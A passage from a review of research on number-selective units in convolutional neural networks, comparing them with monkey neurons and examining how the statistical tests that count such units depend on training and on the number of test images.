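To test whether the number-selective units were useful for judging number, Nasr and colleagues gave the network a version of the monkeys' matching task. They fed the responses of the 3,601 selective units to two dot images into a second network, which had 16 intermediate units and two outputs, for "same number" and "different number". They trained this second network on 4,800 dot images while keeping the object network's weights fixed. It was right 81 per cent of the time on new images, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

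Unlike the object network, the matching network was trained to judge number. Connecting 3,601 units to 16 others takes at least 57,616 adjustable weights, so the matching network could combine many weak cues. Its 81 per cent accuracy shows that the selective units together carried enough information for the task. It is unknown whether they carried more than other units, because Nasr and colleagues did not train a matching network on units that had failed the selectivity test.

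The matching network's mistakes showed the same distance and size effects as those of people and monkeys. Nasr and colleagues plotted how often the network judged two numbers to be the same. The curves again fitted better on compressed axes, and their width showed no significant trend on the logarithmic axis.

Some of this pattern may come from the matching network's training. The second image held 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many items as the first, so the nearest wrong numbers were 7 and 13 for 10 items, and 14 and 26 for 20. The network never had to distinguish 20 from 22. The task required only a tolerance that grew in proportion to the number, which a network could learn even from units that gave more precise information. Nieder and Merten had used the same ratios with their monkeys, so comparing the network with the monkeys is fair, but the training makes the result weaker evidence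 that the units themselves impose Weber's law.

Nasr and colleagues also found that when the matching network made an error, the selective units' average response to their preferred numerosity was 91 per cent of its level on correct trials (P = 0.019). In monkeys, such a drop is informative because the recorded cells might have had nothing to do with the decision. The matching network's only source of information was the selective units, so its errors had to come from their responses or from how it combined them. Some relation between the units' responses and the network's errors is therefore unsurprising.

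### Side by side with monkey cells

Nasr and colleagues describe the network's code as "virtually identical" to that of real neurons. Most of the data for this comparison come from Nieder and Merten, who recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys using the same 16 numbers. The table compares the main features, with monkey figures from the period when the first display was visible.

| | Monkey prefrontal cells (Nieder and Merten) | Network units (Nasr and colleagues) |
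|---|---|---|
| Earlier training on number | Yes, first with 1 to 4 items and then up to 30 | None |
| Selective for number | 150 of 519 (29%) | 3,601 of 37,632 (9.6%) |
| Most common preferred numerosity | 1 | 1 |
| Large preferred numerosities | Rarer, with a slight rise from 26 to 30 | Rarer, with a rise from 26 to 30 |
| Shape of tuning curves | Fit better on compressed axes than on a linear one | Fit better on compressed axes than on a linear one |
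| Width on a logarithmic axis | Nearly constant | No significant trend |
| Response to preferred numerosity on error trials | 71% of that on correct trials | 91% of that on correct trials |

Both distributions of preferred numerosities also rise at the upper end, probably because a cell or unit that would respond most to 35 or 40 items is placed in the group for 30 or just below it. The excess of units that prefer small numbers is harder to attribute to the method and is one of the stronger similarities.

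The tuning curves of the network and the monkeys have similar shapes, but the paper does not compare their widths numerically. In Nieder and Merten's monkeys, the average cell had a Weber fraction of 1.20 and the animals' choices had one of 0.42, making the choices nearly three times as precise. For the network, Nasr and colleagues show that the width stays roughly constant on a logarithmic axis, but two sets of curves could both do this and still differ greatly in precision.

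Nasr and colleagues compared the network's share of number-selective units, 9.6 per cent, with the figure of about 10 per cent in monkeys and crows that had not learned to judge number. This is a sensible comparison for a network with no such training, but it means that the percentage for animals comes from untrained ones, while the tuning curves come from trained ones. The similarity between the two percentages may also be a coincidence. A nerve cell's firing varies from trial to trial even when the picture is the same, whereas a network unit always gives the same response to the same image. Because of this difference in random variation, the same statistical threshold does not select equally strong effects in animals and networks.

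### DeWind's network

In April 2019, three weeks before the study by Nasr and colleagues came out, DeWind posted a similar result in *The number sense is an emergent property*. DeWind also examined a convolutional network that had learned only to recognize objects. Chuang, Hubbard and Austerweil (2020), in *The “Fraction Sense” Emerges from a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, report that it was AlexNet, a widely used network from 2012.

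DeWind described dot arrays by three independent quantities, number, size and spacing, as he and Brannon had done in studying human judgements. His images covered combinations of all three, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a standard set and two control sets. DeWind's images separate number from density better, because arrays with the same number of dots can be crowded or spread out.

His selection rule was also different. A regression measures the share of the variation in each unit's responses (R²) explained by number, by size and by spacing. A unit counts as selective if number explains more than 10 per cent and size and spacing each explain less than 0.1 per cent. The measured effect of size therefore has to be close to zero, not merely undetected by a test.

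DeWind reports that the activity of some units varied with number and not with the size or spacing of the dots. DeWind also reports that the network's ability to tell which of two arrays held more dots closely followed the mathematical curves that describe human and animal performance, and that its patterns of activity for different numbers were ordered along something like a number line. This last finding concerns many units together, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for a single unit.

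Chuang and colleagues repeated the test for single units on VGG16, a deeper object-recognition network, using DeWind's program to generate the images. The 125 images covered every combination of one to five dots, five sizes and five spacings. In the last convolutional layer, 1.53 per cent of the units were selective, compared with 0.056 per cent in the first.

Shuffling the number labels among the images 3,000 times and recounting each time showed how many units would count as number-selective by chance. The share of such units was far above chance in the last layer (p = 0.0003) but not in the first (p = 0.33), so selectivity seems to build up through the network. However, the experiment covered little more than the subitizing range.

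The 1.53 per cent and the 9.6 per cent of Nasr and colleagues measure different things. With 125 images and five levels of size, size would by chance explain about 3 per cent of the variation in the responses of a typical unit that is unaffected by size. DeWind's limit of 0.1 per cent is much lower, so the rule must reject many units that are selective for number. The analysis of variance makes the opposite error and accepts units whose dependence on other quantities is too weak for it to detect.

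### From similar tuning to an explanation of number sense

Nasr and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that the brain and the network share a mechanism. They argue that the workings of the visual system seem to be enough to produce a sense of number, without any part of the brain that specializes in it. They measured the tuning curves, the preferred numerosities and the performance of the matching network. None of these measurements shows how a unit arrives at its response, and systems that work differently can have similar tuning.

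Human-like errors that follow Weber's law are also weak evidence that a network's units respond most strongly to particular numbers, because Stoianov and Zorzi's network obeyed the law with monotonic units.

Networks also contain units selective for other quantities. Chuang and colleagues showed VGG16 pairs of dot arrays and found that 0.082 per cent of the units in its last convolutional layer were selective for the ratio between the two numbers, a small share but more than expected by chance. Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin (2026), in *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing*, found tuning to an item's position in a sequence, such as first or second, both in human brains and in convolutional networks trained on visual tasks. They suggest that such tuning may be an inherent feature of neural processing. If so, units with a preferred number would be one example of this general feature, and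 their presence would not show that the network uses number to classify photographs.

In a University of Tübingen press release carried by the news service idw, Nieder said that the finding makes it possible to explain why newborns and untrained wild animals have a number sense. The paper describes number selectivity as a possible by-product of exposure to natural images. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because the network had gone through about 12 million presentations of labelled photographs before testing, while a newborn has seen almost nothing.

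One way to reconcile them is to treat the network's training as a stand-in for evolution. Similarly, DeWind suggests that the ability to estimate number could have come "for free" with a visual system that evolved to recognize objects and scenes, and that natural selection may not have favoured it directly. On this account, a newborn would inherit a visual system that already responds to number, much as the trained network did when it first saw the dots.

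This would work only if learning to recognize objects creates the selective units. They might instead come from the arrangement of the layers, in which case a network would have them before training. DeWind attributes the number sense to some combination of the two without saying how much each contributes. Nasr and colleagues tested their network only after training, so their results cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the layers' arrangement either.

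## Number-selective units in untrained networks

A team at KAIST, a university in South Korea, took a trained network and destroyed what it had learned, to separate the effect of learning from that of the layers' arrangement. Jang, Kim and colleagues first described the experiment in a 2020 conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. Kim, Jang, Baek, Song and Paik published the full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, in 2021.

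The team randomly shuffled the filter weights within each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers. This kept the same weights in each layer but broke up the arrangements that detect edges and textures. Without training the network further, the researchers showed it images of 1 to 30 dots in three stimulus sets, designed to control for dot size, density and total area. They then selected units with the same analysis of variance that Nasr and colleagues had used.

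In the last convolutional layer, 9.58 per cent of the units were number-selective. Their tuning curves widened in proportion to the preferred numerosity, consistent with Weber's law. Nasr and colleagues found almost the same share, 9.6 per cent, in their trained network, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two networks have different layers and the share depends on the number of test images.

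Nasr and Nieder made a more direct comparison in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* by testing their own network before and after it learned to classify photographs. With displays of zero to four dots, 16.91 per cent of the last layer's units were number-selective before training and 10.47 per cent were after it. So a network can have number-selective units without training, and training may reduce how many it has.

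Shuffling preserves one effect of training, how widely the weights vary. In a companion abstract on faces, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) drew AlexNet's weights at random and found far fewer face-selective units when the weights varied only 52 per cent as much as in the trained network. But Nasr and Nieder used ordinary random starting weights and averaged their results over 100 sets, so number selectivity does not depend on a spread of weights inherited from training.

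### Comparing two displays when the cues mislead

The KAIST team also tested whether the selective units carried enough information to tell which of two images had more dots. They fed the units' responses to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two categories from labelled examples. According to *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an article in the university's research magazine, KAIST Breakthroughs, the classifier succeeded even when total area or dot size conflicted with number. For example, the image with more dots might have the smaller total area, so a classifier that relied on area would choose the wrong image.

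The article concludes that the units encode number independently of other visual cues. Success on trials where another cue is misleading rules out complete reliance on that cue, but the cue could still have a large influence. Comparing accuracy when the cue is misleading with accuracy when it is helpful would measure that influence.

Zorzi and Testolin had made this comparison three years earlier, in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, with a smaller network related to Stoianov and Zorzi's. Its first layer consisted of fixed filters that compared a spot with its surroundings. The second layer started with random weights, and a trained read-out used its activity to choose which of two images held more objects. Zorzi and Testolin tested the network before and after the second layer had learned to reproduce images of object sets. Total area, contour length and item size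 all indicated the correct image in some test pairs and the wrong image in others. The table gives the results for pairs in which one image held twice as many objects as the other.

| | Random second layer | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the cues agreed with number | 99% | 97% |
| Correct when the cues conflicted with number | 65% | 96% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the random network did extract something besides the three cues (area, contour length and item size), possibly density. But misleading cues lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points at a ratio that people find easy, and by more as the numbers came closer together. After learning, they lowered it by one point.

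Choosing the larger number is also an odd test of units that prefer particular numbers. Chen and Verguts (2013) note in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* that peaked tuning suits judging whether two numbers are the same, while a monotonic code suits judging which is larger. The KAIST classifier could have relied mainly on units that preferred the smallest or largest numbers, whose responses fall or rise over most of the range, so its success doesn't show that units that preferred intermediate numbers contributed much.

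### How rising and falling units add up to a peak

The KAIST team attributes the tuned units to monotonic units in earlier layers. Some of these units respond more as the number of dots increases, and others respond less. A later unit adds both kinds of response using random weights, and some of the resulting sums are largest at an intermediate number of dots.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let x be the logarithm of the number of items to base 2, so that x increases by one each time the number doubles. One input rises until there are four items and then stays at 2. The other stays at 3 until there are four items and then falls. The receiving unit adds them, subtracts a threshold of 4 and replaces any negative result with zero:

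output = max(0, min(x, 2) + min(5 − x, 3) − 4)

| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rising input, min(x, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falling input, min(5 − x, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0 at two items, 1 at four and 0 at eight. It peaks at four because the rising input has stopped growing by then and the falling input has not yet begun to shrink. Neither input is itself selective for four. The curve is symmetrical on the logarithmic axis only because the example starts from the logarithm of number.

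The inputs have to saturate, or level off. Two straight ramps, x and 5 − x, add up to 5 at every number. If the receiving unit weights them differently, by a and b, the sum is (a − b)x + 5b, which is another ramp. The threshold can flatten one end of this ramp but cannot create a peak in the middle.

A rectified unit has no upper limit, but a network like AlexNet can still produce inputs that level off, for example by subtraction. If a unit receives x from one source and inhibition from another that starts to respond only above four items, the total is x − max(0, x − 2), which equals min(x, 2). Such combinations should be common because random weights include many negative ones.

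In the example, both inputs bend at exactly four items, so changing their weights would change the peak's height but not its position. When the inputs bend gradually, the peak lies where the loss from the falling input begins to outweigh the gain from the rising one. More weight on the falling input then moves the peak towards smaller numbers.

Jang and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation, where random weighted sums of rising and falling curves produced tuning to every number they tested. They also found it in the shuffled AlexNet, where units that preferred small numbers received strong input from falling units, and units that preferred large numbers from rising ones. This supports the mechanism, though not strongly, because a unit that responds most to few dots would tend to have such inputs however its tuning arose.

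The mechanism also doesn't specify what x measures. If x were the logarithm of density or contour length, the same sum would produce a unit tuned to that quantity instead. Summation explains why a response has a peak, but an earlier stage of the network must keep the peak at the same number when the dots change in size or spacing. Park and Huber take the AlexNet result to suggest that repeated convolution and pooling can remove the influence of these other quantities. Their own untrained layer needed normalization to do this, so depth would have to have the same effect in AlexNet.

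### Older models built on summation

The idea of deriving number detectors from summation units is much older than AlexNet. Dehaene and Changeux (1993), in *Development of elementary numerical abilities*, used it in the model that Roitman and colleagues found consistent with their monotonic cells. The model's retina is a single line, and each dot is a segment of it. Park and Huber explain that filters of different widths cover every position, so that wide and narrow dots produce equal amounts of activity before the summation units add it up.

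Dehaene and Changeux's model controls for size in an explicit first stage, whereas the KAIST mechanism has no separate stage for it. Dehaene and Changeux also built the number detectors into their model, while those in AlexNet arise from random weights. Their detectors are initially unordered. The model can recognize a given number, but it can decide which of two numbers is larger only at a later stage of development. The KAIST classifier likewise had to learn from labelled examples which patterns of activity meant "more".

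Verguts and Fias's 2004 model also places summation units before number-selective ones. Its input is simpler, with one active unit for each object, so the model does not have to account for object size.

Chen and Verguts predict from these models that a brain without training on number should contain only summation cells. The peaked cells in Viswanathan and Nieder's colour-trained monkeys seemed to contradict this prediction. Chen and Verguts replied that those cells might have been monotonic, and simulated 50 rising and 50 falling cells for each of the two brain areas. They fitted the response curves, which followed the logarithm of number, to Roitman and colleagues' recordings and added random noise.

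Without noise, half of such cells would respond most to one item and the other half to five. With noise, some responded most to two, three or four, and their averaged curves resembled the tuning curves from the monkeys. The curve of a cell whose response rises with number flattens at larger numbers, so the cell responds almost equally to four and five, and a little noise can make it seem to prefer four. The simulation also explained why apparent preferences for four were more common among VIP cells than preferences for three, which were more common than preferences for two.

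This doesn't prove that the monkeys' cells were monotonic. The two psychologists chose the noise levels to fit the data, and a broad peak is hard to tell from a noisy slope in recordings that cover only one to five items. But monotonic units in a network could also be miscounted as tuned. Even without added noise, a unit's responses vary with the positions of the dots. If a unit's response rises erratically from 1 to 30 dots, its highest average over a limited set of images may well fall at 26 or 28 rather than 30.

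Nasr and Nieder's untrained network shows signs of this problem. Its preferred numerosities clustered at the ends of the range, which they interpret as a bias towards monotonic units. The tuning curves, each scaled from 0 to 1, had an average standard error of 0.35, compared with 0.043 after training. With errors that large, some of the apparent peaks in the middle of the range are likely to be sampling noise.

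### Did Nasr and colleagues miss the monotonic units?

In their network trained on photographs, Nasr and colleagues had found that summation units made up only 2.3 per cent of the third-last layer, 0.9 per cent of the next and 0.5 per cent of the last. When they set the responses of these units to zero and repeated their analyses, the share of tuned units, their preferred numerosities and their average tuning curves stayed much the same, and accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. They concluded that summation units are not relevant to the number sense.

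Much depends on what they counted. A summation unit had to meet three conditions:

- It had already passed the test for number selectivity.
- Its preferred numerosity was exactly 1 or 30.
- A straight line accounted for more than half of the variation in its tuning curve (R² above 0.5).

The straight-line condition removed most of the candidates. Selective units that preferred 1 or 30 items made up 3.3 per cent of the last layer, but only 0.5 per cent of the layer, or about 190 units, counted as summation units. The other 1,050 or so responded most at one end of the range but did not fit a straight line well enough. Some of these may have had irregular response curves. Others may have had responses that fell steadily but too steeply at first. For example, if a unit's response halves each time the number doubles, a straight line fitted to its responses at the 16 tested numbers gives an R²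 of about 0.46, just below the limit.

Nasr and colleagues would presumably describe a steep curve of this kind as tuning to one item. But when Nasr and Nieder later added an empty display, 20 per cent of the trained network's selective units preferred it. Many units like these would have seemed to prefer one item in the earlier experiment, although their responses fall as the number of items increases from zero.

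Number selectivity is the condition that matters most for the mechanism, because a tuned unit's inputs don't have to be selective for number. One unit in an earlier layer might respond more strongly as either number or dot size increases, and another might respond to dot size alone. A later unit that subtracts the second response from the first can cancel the effect of size, much as inhibition from area units did in Stoianov and Zorzi's network. Nasr and colleagues would have counted neither input as a summation unit, so their removal experiment would have left both in place.

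The experiment also covered only the last three layers, so monotonic units in earlier layers would have continued to send their signals forward. The share of summation units rises from 0.5 per cent in the last layer to 2.3 per cent in the earliest of the three, as expected if monotonic responses come first and later layers combine them.

The definition can therefore explain much of the conflict, but perhaps not all of it. The KAIST network was untrained, while Nasr and colleagues' was trained, and the skewed preferences in Nasr and Nieder's untrained network suggest that monotonic responses are more common before training. The removal experiment shows that pure, nearly linear summation units in the last three layers are unnecessary, but the network may still build its tuned units from rising and falling inputs. A better test would remove every unit in an earlier layer whose response rises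 or falls with number, even if other features also affect that response, and compare the damage with that from removing equally many other units.

### Innate number sense and the role of training

The KAIST result makes one step in DeWind's evolutionary argument unnecessary. If shuffled weights are enough to produce number-selective units, these units do not require a visual system that evolved to recognize objects. Jang and colleagues propose that random variation in the connections of the developing visual pathway could produce number neurons before an animal has seen anything, which would fit reports of such neurons in newly hatched chicks.

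Whether this makes number innate depends on what "innate" means. Zorzi and Testolin distinguish between innate representations, which genes would have to specify directly, and an innate architecture, in which genes specify only the network's general arrangement and how it learns. Untrained networks support the second idea by showing that an animal could have number-selective cells at birth without any genes for number.

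An untrained convolutional network and Zorzi and Testolin's network both have built-in structure, so neither is a model of randomly connected nerve cells. The convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, and brains have no known way of copying connection strengths across the visual field like this. Zorzi and Testolin's network had ready-made spot detectors, which they justify on the grounds that similar cells seem to develop without visual experience.

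Networks with random weights also needed a trained read-out to answer questions about number. Zorzi and Testolin cut the training of their read-out to 184 image pairs, about as much feedback as researchers give to simple vertebrates, and the random network still succeeded at the easier ratios. But studies of newborn babies usually give no feedback and rely on habituation, in which a baby loses interest in a repeated number and looks longer at a new one. Random layers can hold information about number, but they fall short of a working number sense because a small amount of training is needed to make that information usable.

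Random weights also produce units selective for properties other than number. Song and colleagues found units in a shuffled AlexNet that responded more to faces than to 15 other classes of image. *Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks* (Choi, Lee and Paik, 2022) extended the summation mechanism to units that respond to the proportion or difference between two magnitudes. A layer with tens of thousands of random combinations will contain some that happen to vary with almost any property a researcher tests. The existence of number-selective units is therefore weak evidence that number has a special role in vision.

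Object training therefore cannot be credited with creating the units that Nasr and colleagues originally reported, since their network might have had as many before training. Training may still improve the units. After training, Nasr and Nieder's units had much less variable tuning curves and more evenly spread preferences, and *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense* notes that pretraining can improve the numerical abilities of the KAIST network. These tests used dots and simple shapes, and untrained networks do much worse on realistic scenes.

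The number of selective units is a poor measure of this improvement. In Zorzi and Testolin's network, learning raised the number of tuned units only from 108 to 135, while errors on trials with misleading cues fell from 35 to 4 per cent. That network learned from images of object sets, in which number is one of the few things that vary, so learning from photographs may help less.

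## Whether the selectivity survives more test images

How many units pass the selection test also depends on how many images the test uses. Nasr and colleagues used seven images for each of the 48 combinations of number and stimulus set, and 9.6 per cent of the units passed. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test on an object-recognition network and varied only the number of images per combination, from 5 to 100. With 20 images, about 2 per cent of the units passed, and with 80 none did.

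Before training, the network had random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. With seven images per combination, 12.8 per cent of the untrained network's units passed, more than in the trained network, and their averaged tuning curves looked much like those of monkey cells. Most of these units also stopped passing when the number of images increased.

Zhang and Wu concluded that the object network has no number sense and that the selective units resulted from flawed statistics. The KAIST team found a similar share of selective units in its shuffled AlexNet and concluded that number selectivity needs no training. Since the KAIST result depends on the same test, the objection applies to it too.

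### What chance alone would produce

Zhang and Wu's explanation is that 336 images are far too few for a layer of 37,632 units. This can't be quite right, because the analysis of variance tests each unit separately. A larger layer will contain more units that pass by chance, but they will make up the same percentage of the layer.

That percentage is close to 1. A unit that responds at random has a 1 per cent chance of showing an effect of number, and a 99 per cent chance each of showing no effect of the stimulus set and no interaction. If the three tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

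0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0098

or 0.98 per cent. That would be about 369 units, roughly a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found.

Units that pass by chance might come in clusters, because the 49 units of a feature map share the same weights. But even if all 49 always passed or failed together, the layer would still amount to 768 independent draws, and the share of units that pass would typically differ from 0.98 per cent by only about 0.35 percentage points. A chance pattern in the images is harder to rule out. If the few images of six dots happened to have their dots near the centre, many units could respond to that at once.

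The chance rate is also the same for any number of images. If the units in a layer responded at random, about 1 per cent would pass with either 7 or 80 images per combination. Units that never respond to dots cannot pass, so they would lower this figure, but not to zero unless the whole layer were silent. The fall to zero is therefore evidence that the units were not responding at random.

### Dependence too slight for seven images to reveal

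Two of the three requirements are met by a non-significant result, which can mean either that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to detect it. With few images, a unit whose response depends on appearance can therefore be classed as invariant because the test missed the effect.

The table compares three hypothetical units with Zhang and Wu's results. The first responds at random. The second responds strongly to number, in exactly the same way in all three stimulus sets. The third also responds strongly to number, but its average response differs slightly between the sets. The standard deviation of these three averages is a tenth of the standard deviation among images of the same number from the same set. The percentages for the hypothetical units assume bell-shaped variation.

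| | 7 images per combination | 20 images | 80 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in total | 336 | 960 | 3,840 |
| Chance of passing: random unit | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of passing: number unit, no dependence on set | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of passing: number unit, slight dependence on set | 83% | 41% | under 0.1% |
| Share of units that passed in the object network | 9.6% | about 2% | 0% |

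Only the third unit behaves like the units in the network. If the layer had contained a sizeable group of strictly invariant number units, nearly all of them would have passed no matter how many images Zhang and Wu used. The number that passed fell to zero instead, which is good evidence that there was no such group.

Units that no longer count as selective when more images are tested can still carry information about number. The third unit in the table responds to number just as strongly in the last column as in the first. Only the test's ability to detect the unit's slight dependence on the stimulus set has changed.

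With enough images, the test also rejects a unit whether its dependence on the stimulus set is harmless or serious. If a unit's responses are all 5 per cent weaker in one set than in another, its tuning curve still peaks at the same number, so the difference hardly matters. But if a unit prefers four items in one set and eight in the other, that would refute the claim that it is tuned to number.

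Strict invariance is a demanding standard. Most of the 40 students Testolin and colleagues tested did not meet it, and it is unclear whether number neurons do. The monkey recordings also had a limited number of trials. More trials might have reduced the share of selective cells too, although more slowly because a cell's firing varies randomly. The close match between the shares of selective units and selective cells therefore depends on how many images and trials were used.

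### Responses that are mostly zero

Analysis of variance assumes that responses to images of the same kind are roughly normally distributed, with a similar spread for every kind. Rectified units often violate both assumptions. Their responses can't go below zero, so many may be exactly zero and a few large. If a unit outputs zero for every image of 20 dots but responds to some images of one dot, the spread also differs between the two numbers of dots.

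Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded how units in AlexNet responded to about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. In an extreme case, one unit's response was exactly zero for 596,734 of them.

A unit like this could pass the number test by responding to very few images. Say a unit responds equally to three of the 336 dot images and does not respond to the rest, and the three images each show a single dot but come from different stimulus sets. The analysis gives F = 3.0 for number, well above the threshold of about 2.1, and exactly zero for both the stimulus set and the interaction. The unit passes with a preferred numerosity of one, even though it did not respond to 18 of the 21 images of one dot.

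Few units would produce this exact pattern by chance, so the pattern can't explain the 9.6 per cent. But it does show that a unit may be called "number-selective" even if it usually fails to respond to its preferred number. Shuffling the number labels, as Chuang and colleagues did, gives a chance rate that doesn't depend on the shape of the responses, but it would not justify inferring invariance from a non-significant result.

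### A network trained to name the number

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design, which they called Nu-Net, to report the number of items in an image, choosing among the 16 numbers from 1 to 30 that Nasr and colleagues had used. They trained it on 9,600 images, 200 for each combination of number and stimulus set, and it was right on 95.6 per cent of new images of the same kinds.

In Nu-Net's last convolutional layer, 68.4 per cent of units were number-selective. About 60 per cent still were with 100 images per combination, so convolutional units can pass the test with many images. But Nu-Net had an advantage because its training images came from the same three stimulus sets as the test images. Training rewarded it for giving the same answer whichever set an image came from, so it learned to ignore the differences between sets that the test is designed to detect.

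This invariance did not hold when Zhang and Wu made item size vary 50 per cent more than in training. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points to 64.2 per cent, and the share of selective units now shrank as the number of images grew, reaching zero at 100 images per combination. Zhang and Wu took this as a sign that the network had not learned number as an abstract concept. Such a large drop in accuracy after a modest change is strong evidence for that view.

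But the same result weakens their argument about the object network. Nu-Net's accuracy of 64.2 per cent is still far above the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing among 16 numbers, and its answers formed a single peak for the numbers whose errors Zhang and Wu plotted. Its last layer clearly supplied much information about number, or about quantities that vary with it, although none of the layer's units passed the test. The object network could likewise carry such information even though none of its units passed.

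Nu-Net remained very accurate for one, two and four items when their size varied more. Zhang and Wu compare this to subitizing and note that in the object network, too, the units selective for these numbers had distinct tuning curves. The comparison is shaky because two is twice one and four is twice two, but 30 is only 7 per cent more than 28, so Weber's law alone would make the small numbers easier. The network also never had to tell three from four. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, supported publication but asked them to tone down their claims about small numbers.

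### Later counts by the original groups

Neither group that reported the units seems to have answered Zhang and Wu directly, but members of both have since published new counts. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, which came out a year after the critique and does not cite it, Nasr and Nieder used 40 images per combination to get their figure of 10.47 per cent for the trained network. That seems to contradict Zhang and Wu, whose figure had already fallen to about 2 per cent with half as many images.

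Several differences in the experiments could explain this:

- Nasr and Nieder showed only five numbers, from zero to four, so they used 600 images in total. The slightly dependent unit in the table would still pass about two times in three.
- They multiplied the output of every convolutional unit by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. They did this because the empty display would otherwise have produced the same response every time, but the added noise also hides small effects of the stimulus set.
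- The empty display was the same in all three stimulus sets, so for one of the five numbers there was no difference in appearance to detect.

They also tested the network on 0 to 30 items, and 9.3 per cent of the units passed the test for number selectivity. They did not vary the number of images in either experiment, so these results do not show that the selectivity survives a test with more images.

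Jang, one of the KAIST team, returned to the question with new colleagues in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They applied the old criterion to AlexNet and found that 7.7 per cent of the last convolutional layer's units passed before training and 5.7 per cent after training on photographs. They did not correct for the thousands of units tested, so about one percentage point of each figure could be due to chance. Training sharpened the selective units' tuning, raising a selectivity index from 0.569 to 0.948, but the accuracy of a classifier choosing the larger of two numbers from their activity rose only from 84.5 to 85.4 per cent.

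Cho and colleagues do not cite Zhang and Wu either, but they too found that counting selective units is not very informative. They instead used the joint activity of the whole layer and a harder task, in which a linear classifier had to choose which of two arrays of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white dots. On pairs where that array had fewer white dots, the classifier was right 49.9 per cent of the time with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6 per cent with the trained one. This effect of training did not show up in the number of selective units or in the simpler comparison.

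A single score can also mislead in this task. A version of AlexNet trained only on images of random noise got 72.5 per cent of the conflicting pairs right, more than the network trained on photographs. But when the two cues agreed, it got only 52.3 per cent right, compared with 78.9 per cent for the network trained on photographs, so it wasn't better at judging proportion in general.

### Other measures pick out other units

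Researchers also disagree about what counts as selectivity for objects. Gale and colleagues compared several measures of it on the same AlexNet units. One measure, precision, is the share of the 60 photographs that most excite a unit that belong to a single category. The mostly silent unit described above scored 0.98 because 59 of its top 60 photographs showed monarch butterflies, which would make it a butterfly detector by a common standard.

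However, those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch photographs that the network had classified correctly. Another 72 produced no response. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the level that best separated monarchs from everything else, almost all the photographs above it showed something other than a monarch. Any unit would struggle to do well on this last measure, since monarchs made up only about 0.2 per cent of the photographs, but the small share of monarch photographs that exceeded the stricter threshold is a problem regardless.

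Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, found similar disagreement for faces. They applied four common criteria to the units of a network trained to recognize both faces and objects. One, which required a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things, selected up to 20 per cent of the units in a layer. The other three, based on statistical tests or on how much the two sets of responses overlapped, selected at most 3 per cent.

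Lado and Dobs then ranked the network's filters by how much removing each one affected the network. Even the criterion that agreed best with this ranking had a correlation with it of only 0.29 in magnitude. Yet when they trained a classifier to identify faces from the activity of 96 filters chosen by each criterion, all four groups did about equally well. A group of units can therefore support a task without being the units the network depends on most.

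The criteria also agreed with one another less in an untrained network than in a trained one, from the middle layers onwards. If the same is true for number, comparing the shares of selective units before and after training is risky, because the result may depend on the criterion.

### What a sounder test would report

A better test would report the size of each effect as well as its significance. Effect sizes are hard to estimate from few images. With 336 images, number would on average appear to explain 4.5 per cent of the variation in a unit that responds at random, and the interaction 9 per cent. With 3,840 images, these figures fall to 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. With this test, adding images would improve the estimates rather than just cause more units to fail.

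Invariance would need its own positive test. Researchers could decide beforehand how much the stimulus set may influence a unit's response, and accept the unit only if the data rule out a larger influence. DeWind's limit of 0.1 per cent of the variation is a step in this direction, but it only makes sense with thousands of images. Checking whether a unit prefers the same number in every stimulus set would also help, since that separates a harmless change in the strength of its response from a shift in its peak.

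Researchers should measure tuning on different images from the ones they use to select the units and find their preferred numbers. Nieder and Merten split their recordings from monkeys in this way. Nu-Net failed with more varied sizes, which is a reason to also test on kinds of images not used in training or selection.

Gale and colleagues recommend signal detection measures, which account for both how often a unit responds to its category and how often it responds to anything else. Such a measure could show how well a number-selective unit's response separates images of six items from images of four or eight, which an average tuning curve does not show.

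Tests of the whole layer are useful because they don't require any unit to pass a threshold. Cho and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, using all the activity in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On new images, the classifier was right 21.4 per cent of the time with the untrained network and 29.2 per cent with the trained one, while guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The layer therefore holds information that distinguishes the numbers, however many of its units are selective. But the classifier could have got some of that information from a combination of other quantities that changed with number, since each family of images controlled only the dots' size, their total area or the extent of the display.

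## Tests with realistic images and decoding from whole layers

Most of the tests so far used dots or simple shapes on a plain background, although many of the networks had learned from photographs. A network that represents the number of dogs or chairs in a photograph might fail on dots because it has never processed anything like them. Brandes and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could explain why Zhang and Wu found no selective units when they used more test images.

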